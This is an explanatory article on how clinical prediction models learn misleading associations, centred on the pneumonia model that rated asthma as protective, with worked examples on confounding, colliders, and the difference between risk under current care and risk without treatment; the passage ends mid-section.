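# Spurious associations in clinical data: asthma and pneumonia deaths, smoking and COVID-19, and what they mean for medical prediction models

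## What prediction models learn from medical records

A clinical prediction model uses data from past patients to estimate the probability that a patient will have some outcome, such as death or a heart attack. Doctors use these probabilities to help decide whom to admit, monitor or treat. Some patterns in the records look absurd. In the mid-1990s, a program that learned rules from the records of pneumonia patients produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, as the computer scientist Rich Caruana (2017) recounts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, studies that found few smokers among patients raised the possibility that smoking protects against the disease. Results like these can come from accurate records and correct arithmetic.

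### Fitting and scoring a model

Take a model for the risk of dying in hospital. Its developers start with a table that has one row per past patient, columns for age, blood pressure, diagnoses and test results, and a last column for whether the patient died. They choose a formula with adjustable numbers, and a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the last column. In logistic regression, a traditional choice in medicine, each feature x has a coefficient b, and the formula is a sum:

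log odds of death = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.10 gives odds of 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 and log odds of −2.197. Raising e to the power −2.197 gives back the odds, 0.111, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives back the probability, 0.111 / 1.111 = 0.10.

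Adding a coefficient b to the log odds multiplies the odds by e to the power b. This multiplier is an odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. If a diagnosis has a coefficient of −0.693, its odds ratio is 0.5, and it lowers a patient's predicted probability of death from 0.10 to about 0.053. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the probability from 0.10 to about 0.18 rather than 0.20, because doubling the odds less than doubles the probability.

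*Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) explains that the computer picks the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most likely, without assuming anything about what causes what. Neural networks and other flexible methods replace the sum with a more elaborate formula, but they too aim to match the recorded outcomes. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes the records as a complex reflection of patients' health, the people who provide care and the systems they work in.

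Developers score a finished model on held-out patients, whose outcomes played no part in the fitting. *Development and validation of a patient-level model to predict dementia*, for example, used a random 75% of people for fitting and the other 25% for testing. The usual score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). When the outcome is death, each held-out patient who died is paired with each one who survived, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. If two patients with predicted risks of 0.30 and 0.08 died, and three with risks of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 survived, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

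Holding patients out matters because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit chance patterns in the patients used to build it, which is called overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* how misleading a model's score on those same patients can be. Using data on 20,207 injured patients from a clinical trial, they fitted models of death within 28 days with four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. The model fitted to all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. Models fitted to small samples, each scored on its own sample, had AUCs ranging from 0.7 to just under 1.

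Even a properly measured AUC shows only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of an ovarian cancer model with an AUC of 0.91. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would stay the same, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would fall far below any threshold for advanced surgery. They therefore recommend also checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, and hold that no AUC value is high enough to label a model useful.

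A more basic limit, which better calibration does not remove, is that the held-out patients came to the same hospitals in the same years and saw the same doctors. Suppose those doctors send everyone with a certain diagnosis straight to intensive care, and most of these patients recover because of it. The diagnosis will then be associated with survival in both the 75% and the 25%, and a model that treats it as a sign of low risk will have a higher AUC for doing so. Collins and colleagues call it a misnomer to describe the two parts of a random split as independent.

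External validation, which uses data from another source, is a harder test, but a second hospital with the same practices will show the same pattern. Many models are never tested this way. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of 75 studies of intensive-care patients with sepsis, found external validation in 27 and prospective evidence in three. A high AUC is good evidence that past patterns recur in similar data, but it cannot establish why they occur.

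### Forecasting, causing and changing care

Arnold and colleagues use blood clots, a common complication of cancer, to separate questions that are often hard to tell apart in a single list of coefficients, including whether a factor predicts a clot and whether it causes one. D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood only once the clotting system is active, predicts clots well. When a research team used an algorithm to select from twenty candidate predictors, only D-dimer and the site of the tumour remained. But D-dimer is a marker of clots, not a cause, so a drug that only cleared it from the blood would not prevent them.

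A factor can predict an outcome without causing it. To learn how much chemotherapy raises the risk of a clot, doctors need to compare patients who differ in chemotherapy but are otherwise alike, and the coefficients of a prediction model do not provide that comparison. Dyer (2025), in *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research*, describes the common mistake of entering a patient's details into a risk calculator, changing one entry, and reading the drop in risk as the benefit the patient would get from making that change. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, give the example of people with heart failure, among whom an earlier hospital stay may predict death, though no one proposes refusing admissions to save lives.

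If a hospital starts giving a blood thinner to every cancer patient above some predicted risk of a clot, it needs other evidence, such as a trial of the drug, to estimate the effect of the new policy, because the model describes patients whom doctors treated before the change. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where ignoring this does harm. A model correctly predicts short survival for lung cancer patients with fast-growing tumours, so doctors withhold palliative radiotherapy, believing these patients will not live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients die sooner without it, and the model's forecast of a poor outcome still looks accurate.

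Choosing the model that predicts outcomes best does not solve the problem either. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025), in *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, simulated a treatment that mainly helped very ill patients, few of whom went untreated. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted outcomes better than a simple linear model but estimated the treatment's effect less accurately. Its errors were concentrated where there were few untreated patients, and errors there have little effect on an overall accuracy score.

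Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that prediction models without a causal basis are futile or harmful. They argue that such a model is meant to estimate a probability, and its predictors need not be causes. That seems right for planning beds or deciding which patients to watch more closely. But the lack of a causal basis becomes a problem when someone uses the forecast to choose a treatment or reads a coefficient as advice.

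### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Researchers who want to answer a causal question usually begin by drawing their assumptions as a causal diagram, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Three small diagrams cover most of what can go wrong, and *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all three with gum disease.

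A **confounder** is a common cause of the factor under study and the outcome. People who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. The diagram has two arrows, both starting from social position:

bookshelves ← social position → gum disease

Richer and better educated people buy more books and see a dentist more often. Owning bookshelves is therefore associated with having healthier teeth, although neither causes the other, and giving people bookshelves would not improve their teeth.

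A **mediator** is a step on the path from the factor to the outcome:

social position → ability to pay for dental care → gum disease

Here the first variable affects the last at least partly through the middle one, called a mediator, so the association between them is causal. Medical treatment is often a mediator, because a diagnosis can affect survival through the care it leads to.

A **collider** is a variable that two others influence, so that two arrowheads meet at it:

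poor tooth cleaning → gum disease ← faulty immune response

In the whole population, how well people clean their teeth may be unrelated to how well their immune systems work. Among people with gum disease, however, good cleaning is associated with poor immunity, although neither affects the other. Something must have caused the disease, so if a person who has it keeps very clean teeth, a faulty immune response is the likely explanation. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, point out that this distortion can arise in two ways. An analyst may adjust for the collider, which in this example is gum disease, or the collider may affect who is in the data, as when a study covers only people in hospital or only people who took a test.

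### When to adjust

Adjusting for a variable means comparing people who are alike on it, either by splitting them into groups or by adding the variable to the regression. The diagrams show when this helps. Adjusting for a confounder usually helps, and adjusting for a collider does not. Whether to adjust for a mediator depends on the question, because adjusting removes the part of the effect that runs through the mediator. This is wrong if the analyst wants the total effect, but it may be right if the analyst wants only the direct effect, which is the part that does not run through the mediator.

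It is impossible to tell from the data which case applies. D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023) showed this in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* by simulating sets of 100 observations with a factor X, an outcome Y and a third variable Z. In every set, the slope of Y on X is 1 and the correlation between X and Z is 0.7, but the role of Z differs from set to set.

| Role of Z | True effect of X on Y | Estimate without Z | Estimate adjusting for Z |
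|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mediator | 1 in total, 0 direct | 1 | 0.00 |
| Collider | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

Adjusting for a collider biases an estimate, but so does failing to adjust for a confounder. Adjusting only for values of Z from before the exposure gives some protection against both errors. When D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues did this, they recovered the correct total effect in all three cases. The approach failed in a fourth case, where Z came early but was itself a collider between two unmeasured causes, one of X and one of Y. The estimate was 0.88 instead of 1, which is a fairly small error, and several statisticians consider this structure rare in practice.

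Dyer gives the general form of the rule, known as the backdoor criterion. The analyst lists every path between exposure and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the exposure, then adjusts for enough variables to block all of those paths, and for nothing that the exposure causes. This usually means adjusting for confounders, but not always for all of them, because one variable may block several paths and make the others unnecessary. In the chemotherapy example, tumour size affects both the decision to treat and the risk of a clot, so Arnold and colleagues adjust for it, along with age, sex and tumour site. They leave out platelet count because it lies on the causal path from chemotherapy to the clot.

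A variable can also be both a mediator and a collider. Birthweight is a mediator because smoking in pregnancy lowers it, and low birthweight is associated with infant death. It is also a collider because other dangers to the child lower it too. Hernán and colleagues describe how, after adjustment for birthweight, low-birthweight babies die less often if their mothers smoked. An algorithm that selects variables by strength of association would readily select birthweight.

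### What makes an association spurious

In statistics, a spurious association is one that is not causal but arises from chance or a third variable. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed the literature in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found that researchers call a pattern spurious when it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is one a human would not use, or does social harm. They also show why the statistical definition is a poor guide to usefulness. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the link is spurious in the statistical sense, yet someone without a tide table could use moonlight to forecast the tide quite well.

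The value of a prediction in medicine depends on how it is used, so "spurious" here means misleading for a stated question, even when the pattern in the data is real. Griffith and colleagues explain that a model trained on Londoners who took a COVID-19 test may predict results well among people tested in the north-east of England, provided that both regions select people for testing in the same way. Collider bias may even improve its accuracy. The same model predicts infection less well in the general population, because the patterns that helped it are specific to the tested group. Caruana likewise calls the asthma rule a true pattern in the data. The rule can be sound for forecasting deaths under the care that hospitals already give, but dangerous for deciding whom to send home.

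## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

The asthma rule came from the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, a mid-1990s collaboration between doctors and machine learning researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) write in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that the project aimed to identify patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) whom doctors could safely treat at home, at lower cost. Doctors who were unsure whether to admit a patient could consult the model, which would ideally need only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper.

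### The patients and the methods

The project's main dataset covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 hospitals across 23 US states in 1987 and 1988. The researchers used data from 9,847 patients to build models that predicted death in hospital, and data from the other 4,352 to test them. The possible predictors included age, asthma, other diseases, wheezing, blood tests and chest X-ray findings.

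One of the methods was a rule learner, a program that searches the records for rules of the form "if a patient has these findings, predict this outcome". Ambrosino and colleagues give two examples. One predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, and the other predicts high risk for anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60. A second program then chose which rules to keep, using a penalty the researchers set for each kind of mistake. The worse mistake was to label a patient who later died as low-risk. When both mistakes had the same penalty, the chosen rules labelled 98.9% of the test patients low-risk, and 9.8% of those patients died. When the penalty for the worse mistake was 30 times as large, the rules labelled 34.9% low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 patients died. That is about 1%, the death rate the project's doctors thought a useful model should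 achieve.

All 14,199 patients were in hospital, so the data included nobody whom doctors had sent home. Ambrosino and colleagues list this as a limitation. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) explain in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that the project therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. This assumption fails for any group that survives because of hospital care. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested it, but the researchers considered that unethical. They suggested a trial that would give the model to only some doctors.

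The 1997 study compared eight methods on these patients, including the rule learner, logistic regression and a neural network. It measured each model's error rate as the share of patients predicted to survive who died. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. Across the whole range examined, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

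The larger AUC advantage often quoted for the neural network over logistic regression comes from a different group of patients. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) studied 2,287 people whom doctors in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax had treated between 1991 and 1994, some at home and some in hospital. It also used a broader outcome: death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. The researchers trained eleven models on 1,601 patients and tested them on the other 686. The best neural network had an AUC of 0.863, and logistic regression had 0.774.

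That gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 when the researchers trained it on only 1,200 patients, and they suspected that their way of selecting variables had lowered its score on the full set. The rule learner scored 0.851, not significantly different from the network's score.

Cooper and colleagues also estimated what would happen if doctors followed the network. At one threshold, it would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent home 280, of whom five had a dire outcome. Extending the reduction in admissions to US emergency departments gave estimated savings of about $1.48 billion a year in 1994 dollars. But doctors had admitted 132 of the network's 394 patients, and the estimate assumes that they would have done just as well at home.

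### Why the researchers set the network aside

According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the network was never used on patients because the researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the network had too and might recommend sending asthmatics home.

The team could have fixed the asthma problem itself, for instance by removing that feature and retraining the network. But they could not interpret the network, and they worried that it contained similar patterns they did not know about. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia receive especially aggressive treatment, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend against admitting them. The researchers decided to use only models they could interpret, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression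 model also had a negative weight for asthma, but they could see it and change it.

This account dates from about twenty years after the events. The 1995 and 1997 papers do not print the asthma rule, although the 1997 team generated 738 rules. In the 2005 study, asthma was available to every model, but it is not among the 22 variables in the final rules, the 102 in the logistic regression or the 46 in a third model with automatic predictor selection. The pattern therefore probably comes from the data on the 14,199 inpatients. It might well be weaker in the 2005 data, where some admissions to intensive care counted as bad outcomes. If asthmatics often went to intensive care, those admissions would have raised their rate of bad outcomes.

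### The same pattern in 2015

A new model found the same pattern again, which is the best evidence that it was real. Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 inpatients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died, and fitted a model that adds up a readable curve for each of 46 features, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death, even though the model also accounted for age, other diseases and test results.

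Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, like the asthmatics, received earlier and more aggressive care. They recommended investigating further before removing or editing the two terms. In the 2017 account, Caruana adds heart disease and offers the same explanation.

The chest pain finding may have another explanation. In the 1997 list of variables, the feature is "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia can cause when it inflames the lining of the lung. This pain may prompt otherwise healthy people to go to hospital early in the infection, whereas a long history of chest pain suggests a heart patient whom doctors already know well.

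None of these papers reports how many patients had asthma or what share of those patients died. Readers therefore cannot compare the raw death rates or see how much of the difference remained after adjustment. The comparison group may also include patients with asthma, because the database recorded "no asthma" whenever the medical record did not mention it.

### Asthma in later hospital studies

Later research has found the same pattern beyond American hospitals of the 1980s, mostly in patients with influenza or COVID-19, both of which can cause pneumonia. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* (2024) combined the results of Spanish studies of COVID-19. Among hospital patients, the odds ratio for death with asthma was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.68 to 0.79. Among all patients, the link was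 clear at age 60 and over, where the odds ratio was also 0.73. Under 60, the odds ratio was 0.97, but its interval, 0.70 to 1.34, is too wide to rule out a similar link.

Other COVID-19 estimates also suggest lower mortality among patients with asthma, but with less certainty. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* (2021) pooled seven studies with 10,136 patients and found an odds ratio of 0.87 (interval 0.68 to 1.10). *In-hospital severe COVID-19 in a philanthropic tertiary hospital setting* (2022), a single-hospital study, found a hazard ratio of 0.69 after adjusting for other differences between the patients. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups die over time. The interval ran from 0.39 to 1.23, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no difference or a modest harm.

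*Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2012) covered 1,520 patients in 75 UK hospitals during the 2009 pandemic. Among asthmatics, 11.2% needed intensive care or died, compared with 19.8% of other patients. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.51, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.72.

*Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality* (2022), a national cohort study, seems to contradict all this. In it, people with both asthma and pneumonia had 1.56 times the death rate of people without asthma. But the comparison group was people without asthma in general, whether or not they had pneumonia, so the higher rate may simply reflect the danger of pneumonia. For asthmatics without pneumonia, the ratio was 1.02.

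### Intensive care

In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues explain the asthma pattern by stating that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to an intensive care unit, where treatment was so effective that their risk of dying fell below that of other patients. Caruana's 2017 account is more tentative. In it, the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule at a meeting, and the doctors reasoned that most asthmatics were probably admitted at once, possibly to intensive care.

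If this is right, intensive care is a mediator:

asthma → intensive care → survival

On this account, having asthma actually lowered the risk of death in those hospitals because it led to intensive care. Intensive care does not cause asthma, so it is not a confounder.

The older papers do not test this explanation. None of the 46 features records intensive care or any other treatment. The 2005 dataset recorded both asthma and intensive care, which would have allowed a simple check, but Cooper and colleagues do not report how often asthmatics received intensive care.

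The explanation also works only if intensive care is very effective. Suppose that, with ordinary care, 20% of asthmatics and 11% of other patients would die. If every asthmatic went to intensive care, it would have to prevent 45% of their deaths just to match the other patients' death rate. If only half went, and all asthmatics faced the same risk beforehand, it would have to prevent 90% of the deaths among those who went.

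Some later evidence fits this explanation. *Outcomes and risk factors with COVID-19 or influenza in hospitalized asthma patients* (Dupont, Couffignal and colleagues, 2022) studied 9,009 COVID-19 patients and two seasons of influenza patients in Paris hospitals. Asthmatics went to intensive care more often than other patients and died less often. However, they were younger, and these comparisons did not adjust for age. Most asthmatics did not receive intensive care; 31% of those with COVID-19 did, and 21% to 23% of those with influenza.

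Two other studies suggest that access to intensive care does not fully explain the asthmatics' better outcomes. In the UK influenza data, 11.2% of asthmatics either received intensive care or died, so at most 11.2% received intensive care. The combined figure was higher among the other patients, so the asthmatics' advantage there does not seem to come from being sent to intensive care more readily.

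*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. These figures are unadjusted, and doctors may have moved asthmatics to intensive care earlier in their illness. But because all the patients received intensive care, a difference in who received it cannot explain the gap. Six of the 17 patients whose asthma was flaring up died (35.3%), so the lower death rate did not extend to them, though the group is very small.

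### Earlier care and milder illness

The doctors at the project meeting also suggested that people with asthma may seek help sooner when their breathing gets worse, because they pay close attention to it. Early treatment could save some of them. Arriving early could also make them look healthier on admission, because the infection has had less time to develop.

The 1987–88 data cannot settle this because none of the 46 features records how long a patient had been ill. *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*, a US study of the 2009 pandemic, offers an indirect test. It found that 50% of patients with asthma received antiviral drugs within two days of falling ill, compared with 39% of other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the 72 patients aged 10 to 17, the gap was much larger, at 89% compared with 38%. This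 suggests that adolescents with asthma were treated earlier, but the pneumonia project studied only adults.

The asthmatics in hospital might also have been less ill than other patients because doctors admitted them more readily. A doctor who regards asthma as dangerous may admit an asthmatic with mild pneumonia but send home a similar patient without asthma. Hospital records would then contain many mildly ill asthmatics and few mildly ill people without asthma. A later section covers such selection effects.

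This alone can produce a large difference in deaths. Suppose that 2% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases die, whether or not the patient has asthma. If 70% of the admitted asthmatics are mild cases but only 30% of the other patients are, the death rates are:

- asthmatics: 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%
- other patients: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%

The odds ratio is 0.47, although asthma has no effect on anyone's chance of dying and every patient receives the same care.

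A model that knew exactly how ill each patient was would find no difference, because asthmatics and other patients have the same death rate within each level of severity. Real measurements are less exact. Suppose the records classify 80% of mild cases and 80% of severe cases correctly:

| Severity in the records | Deaths among asthmatics | Deaths among other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3.7% | 8.6% |
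| Severe | 13.4% | 18.3% |

Asthma still looks protective in both rows. Adjusting for recorded severity, with the two rows weighted equally, reduces the difference from 7.2 percentage points to 4.9. The 1987–88 records were similarly imprecise. For example, any heart rate up to 124 counted as normal. This explanation therefore remains possible even though the models had access to many test results.

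Evidence from the UK influenza patients counts against the idea that asthmatics were admitted with milder illness, at least in that setting. MDedge's *Asthma Blunted Worst H1N1 Outcomes*, a news report on the same 1,520 patients, describes the asthmatics as just as sick as the others when they arrived. Asthmatics also did better than patients with no illness besides influenza, so the poor health of the comparison group does not explain the gap. The pneumonia papers do not show whether American hospitals in 1987 admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia.

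### What the other features do to the asthma term

In a model with many features, the asthma term compares patients with and without asthma who have the same recorded oxygen level, breathing rate, wheezing and so on. This can make asthma look protective even if both groups die at the same rate overall.

Low blood oxygen is a sign of severe pneumonia, but asthma can also cause it by narrowing the airways. Suppose there are 100 asthmatics and 100 other patients, half of each group has severe pneumonia, and the death rates are still 2% for mild cases and 20% for severe ones. Overall, 11% of each group dies. Every severe case has low oxygen, as do 40% of the mild cases with asthma and 10% of the mild cases without it. Among patients with low oxygen, 14.9% of the 70 asthmatics die, compared with 18.4% of the 55 others. Asthma appears protective in these patients because it can cause low oxygen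 even when the pneumonia is mild. In the terms of the previous section, low oxygen is a collider because both asthma and severe pneumonia cause it.

The 1997 study used the most abnormal value from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital, so some values may reflect treatment that had already begun. If doctors quickly relieved an asthmatic patient's breathing difficulty, the worst recorded values might be better than they would otherwise have been. Adjusting for these values would then remove part of that treatment's benefit from the asthma term.

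These effects could have changed the size of the asthma term in the logistic regression and in the 2015 model. They cannot explain the original rule as Caruana and colleagues quote it, because its only condition is a history of asthma and it does not adjust for oxygen or anything else. A difference in age could explain the rule but not the 2015 term, since the 2015 model included age.

### Asthma drugs

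It is also possible that asthma, or the drugs people take for it, really does protect patients. Many asthmatics inhale corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation in the airways. However, MDedge reports that in the UK influenza data, people who took inhaled steroids for other conditions had no better outcomes, so the drugs are unlikely to be the full explanation.

Dupont and colleagues compared asthmatics whose hospital reports mentioned inhaled steroids with those whose reports did not. For COVID-19, the odds ratio for intensive care or death was 0.78, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.16. In the two influenza seasons it was 1.14 and 2.26, and only the 2.26 differed clearly from 1. People with worse asthma are more likely to need these drugs, so an odds ratio above 1 does not show that the drugs do harm. The results also give no consistent sign of protection.

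Steroids by mouth or injection are another possible explanation, because doctors give them to asthmatics more often. In the US influenza study, 61% of asthmatics received them in hospital, compared with 29% of other patients. *Glucocorticoid Treatment in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (2025) reviews the evidence on these drugs in influenza. In one analysis of 21 observational studies, patients who received them had 3.9 times the odds of dying within a month. In another, the odds ratio was 2.30 across 15 studies but 1.31, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.80, in the five that adjusted for differences between patients. The drop suggests that much of the apparent harm arose because doctors gave steroids to sicker patients. Even so, these studies don't support the idea that steroids explain the asthmatics' lower death rate in influenza. They also don't show how steroids affected the pneumonia patients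 of 1987 and 1988, who had many kinds of infection.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they have different consequences for a patient with asthma. If intensive care kept asthmatics alive, sending them home would be dangerous. But a mildly ill asthmatic might do as well at home as anyone else with mild pneumonia if hospitals just admitted more of the mild cases among asthmatics. Caruana and colleagues write that asthmatics have a much higher risk if they are not in hospital. That is a reasonable medical judgement and a good reason for caution, but the data cannot confirm it because all 14,199 patients were in hospital.

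## Risk under current care and risk without treatment

A doctor deciding whether to send a pneumonia patient home needs to know how likely the patient is to die at home. The pneumonia project's models instead estimated the risk of dying in hospital with whatever treatment the hospitals gave.

### Two risks for the same patient

The **risk under current care** is the probability of the outcome given the treatment that such patients received in the training data. In symbols, it is an ordinary conditional probability:

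P(death | features)

The **risk without treatment** is the probability of the outcome if the patient did not receive the treatment being decided on. When the decision is about admission to hospital, it is:

P(death if not admitted | features)

This probability covers everyone with those features, including those whom doctors admitted, and nobody saw how the admitted patients would have fared at home. Statisticians write Yᵃ for the outcome a patient would have under treatment a. In *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023) define the target of such a model as E[Yᵃ | X], the average of that outcome among patients with features X. If Y is 1 for death and 0 for survival, and a means "not admitted", this average is the risk without treatment.

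An invented example shows how much the two risks can differ. The treatment is intensive care, which doctors give to most asthmatics but few other patients.

| | Share given intensive care | Deaths with it | Deaths without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthmatics | 80% | 5% | 20% | 8.0% |
| Other patients | 20% | 4% | 10% | 8.8% |

The last column is a weighted average. For asthmatics it is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8.0%, and for the others 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.8%. We assume for now that doctors chose at random who got intensive care within each group, so the patients who did not get it show what would have happened to the rest without it.

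A model fitted to these records would correctly associate asthma with a lower risk of death, with an odds ratio of 0.90. But among patients who don't receive intensive care, asthmatics die twice as often as others, and among those who do, they die slightly more often. Asthma looks protective only because of how doctors allocated intensive care. If doctors had sent 20% of asthmatics there instead of 80%, their overall death rate would have been 17%.

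Suppose a hospital adopts the model and withholds intensive care from anyone whose predicted risk is below 8.5%. Among 1,000 asthmatics and 1,000 other patients, 1,000 would have received intensive care under past practice. The same number would receive it under the new rule, but all of them would be patients without asthma.

| How the hospital allocates 1,000 places | Deaths among asthmatics | Deaths among others | Total |
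|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 80 | 88 | 168 |
| To patients with a risk under current care of at least 8.5% | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| To patients with a risk without intensive care of at least 15% | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The last rule does best because intensive care prevents 15 deaths per 100 asthmatics but only 6 per 100 other patients. Patients at high risk without treatment do not always benefit much from it, since some will die whatever doctors do. The benefit is the difference between the risk without treatment and the risk with it, so a tool for choosing treatment should ideally estimate both.

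In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) call risk under current care "effective" risk and risk without treatment "underlying" risk. In their model of the 1980s pneumonia data, a history of asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18%, and a history of chest pain by more than 30%, after adjustment for the other recorded features. All three figures describe effective risk. They warn that models trained on such data can systematically underestimate these patients' underlying risk, but the figures do not show by how much.

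### The wrong question

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that the pneumonia model was sound as a forecast of survival with usual inpatient care, and that the error lay in using it to predict survival at home. The pneumonia researchers had stated the assumption linking survival in hospital to survival at home, but it failed for asthmatics.

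In this account, later writers overlooked the stated assumption and so misdiagnosed the problem. Some blamed machine learning for picking up subtle patterns without understanding their context, and others blamed distorted data. Lasko and colleagues credit the 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues with exposing the problem through a readable model. But they object to its remedy, which was to change by hand the weights of the asthma term and any other terms that seemed counterintuitive. They think the researchers should instead have pointed out that the model was being applied to the wrong question.

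The invented example supports this objection. If an editor sets the asthma term to zero, the model gives asthmatics the same 8.8% risk as everyone else, which is less than half their 20% risk without intensive care. The other patients' figure is also too low, at 8.8% instead of 10%, but it doesn't look odd enough for an editor to notice. An editor could raise the asthma term until the model gave asthmatics 20%, but would have to get that number from another source.

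Editing also depends on someone noticing that a term looks wrong. Suppose a disease quadruples the risk of death without treatment but only doubles it under current care. Its term raises the predicted risk, as expected, so a doctor reading the model would probably leave it unchanged, and the model would still underestimate the danger of withholding treatment.

Caruana takes a more favourable view of the original model. In the slides for a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he describes it as correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but in need of repair before it is used to decide on treatment. An insurer forecasting deaths among next year's inpatients needs to know the risk under current care, and removing the asthma term would make that forecast worse. Caruana and his critics therefore agree that the model can be right for one use and wrong for another,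 but they disagree about whether editing it is an adequate repair. Editing can remove a known danger, but it does not turn a forecast under current care into an estimate of what would happen to patients at home.

Choosing what a model should predict is also harder than it looks. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (2017) uses the asthma case to argue that doctors need an estimate of how a patient will fare without treatment. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) proposes predicting the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. In the invented example, the same care could mean intensive care for everyone, with death rates of 5% for asthmatics and 4% for other patients; intensive care for no one, with rates of 20% and 10%; or intensive care for a random half of each group, with rates of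 12.5% and 7%. Asthmatics have the higher death rate in each case, but the rates differ so much that a developer has to specify the treatment before fitting a model.

### Ignoring or excluding treated patients

Most training data include some patients who received the treatment in question and some who did not. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) examine the common ways developers handle this and find "causal blind spots" in each.

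The simplest choice is to ignore treatment, as the pneumonia project did, and predict risk under current care. Van Geloven and colleagues give a more recent example, QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. It predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but its developers ignored that some people started statins during those years. Someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug. A high predicted risk means that similar patients did badly with the care they received, but doctors cannot tell from it whether more aggressive care would have helped them.

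A developer might instead exclude the treated patients and fit the model to the rest. In the invented example this gives the correct risk for asthmatics, 20%, but only because the doctors chose whom to treat at random. Real doctors tend to give intensive care to the sickest patients.

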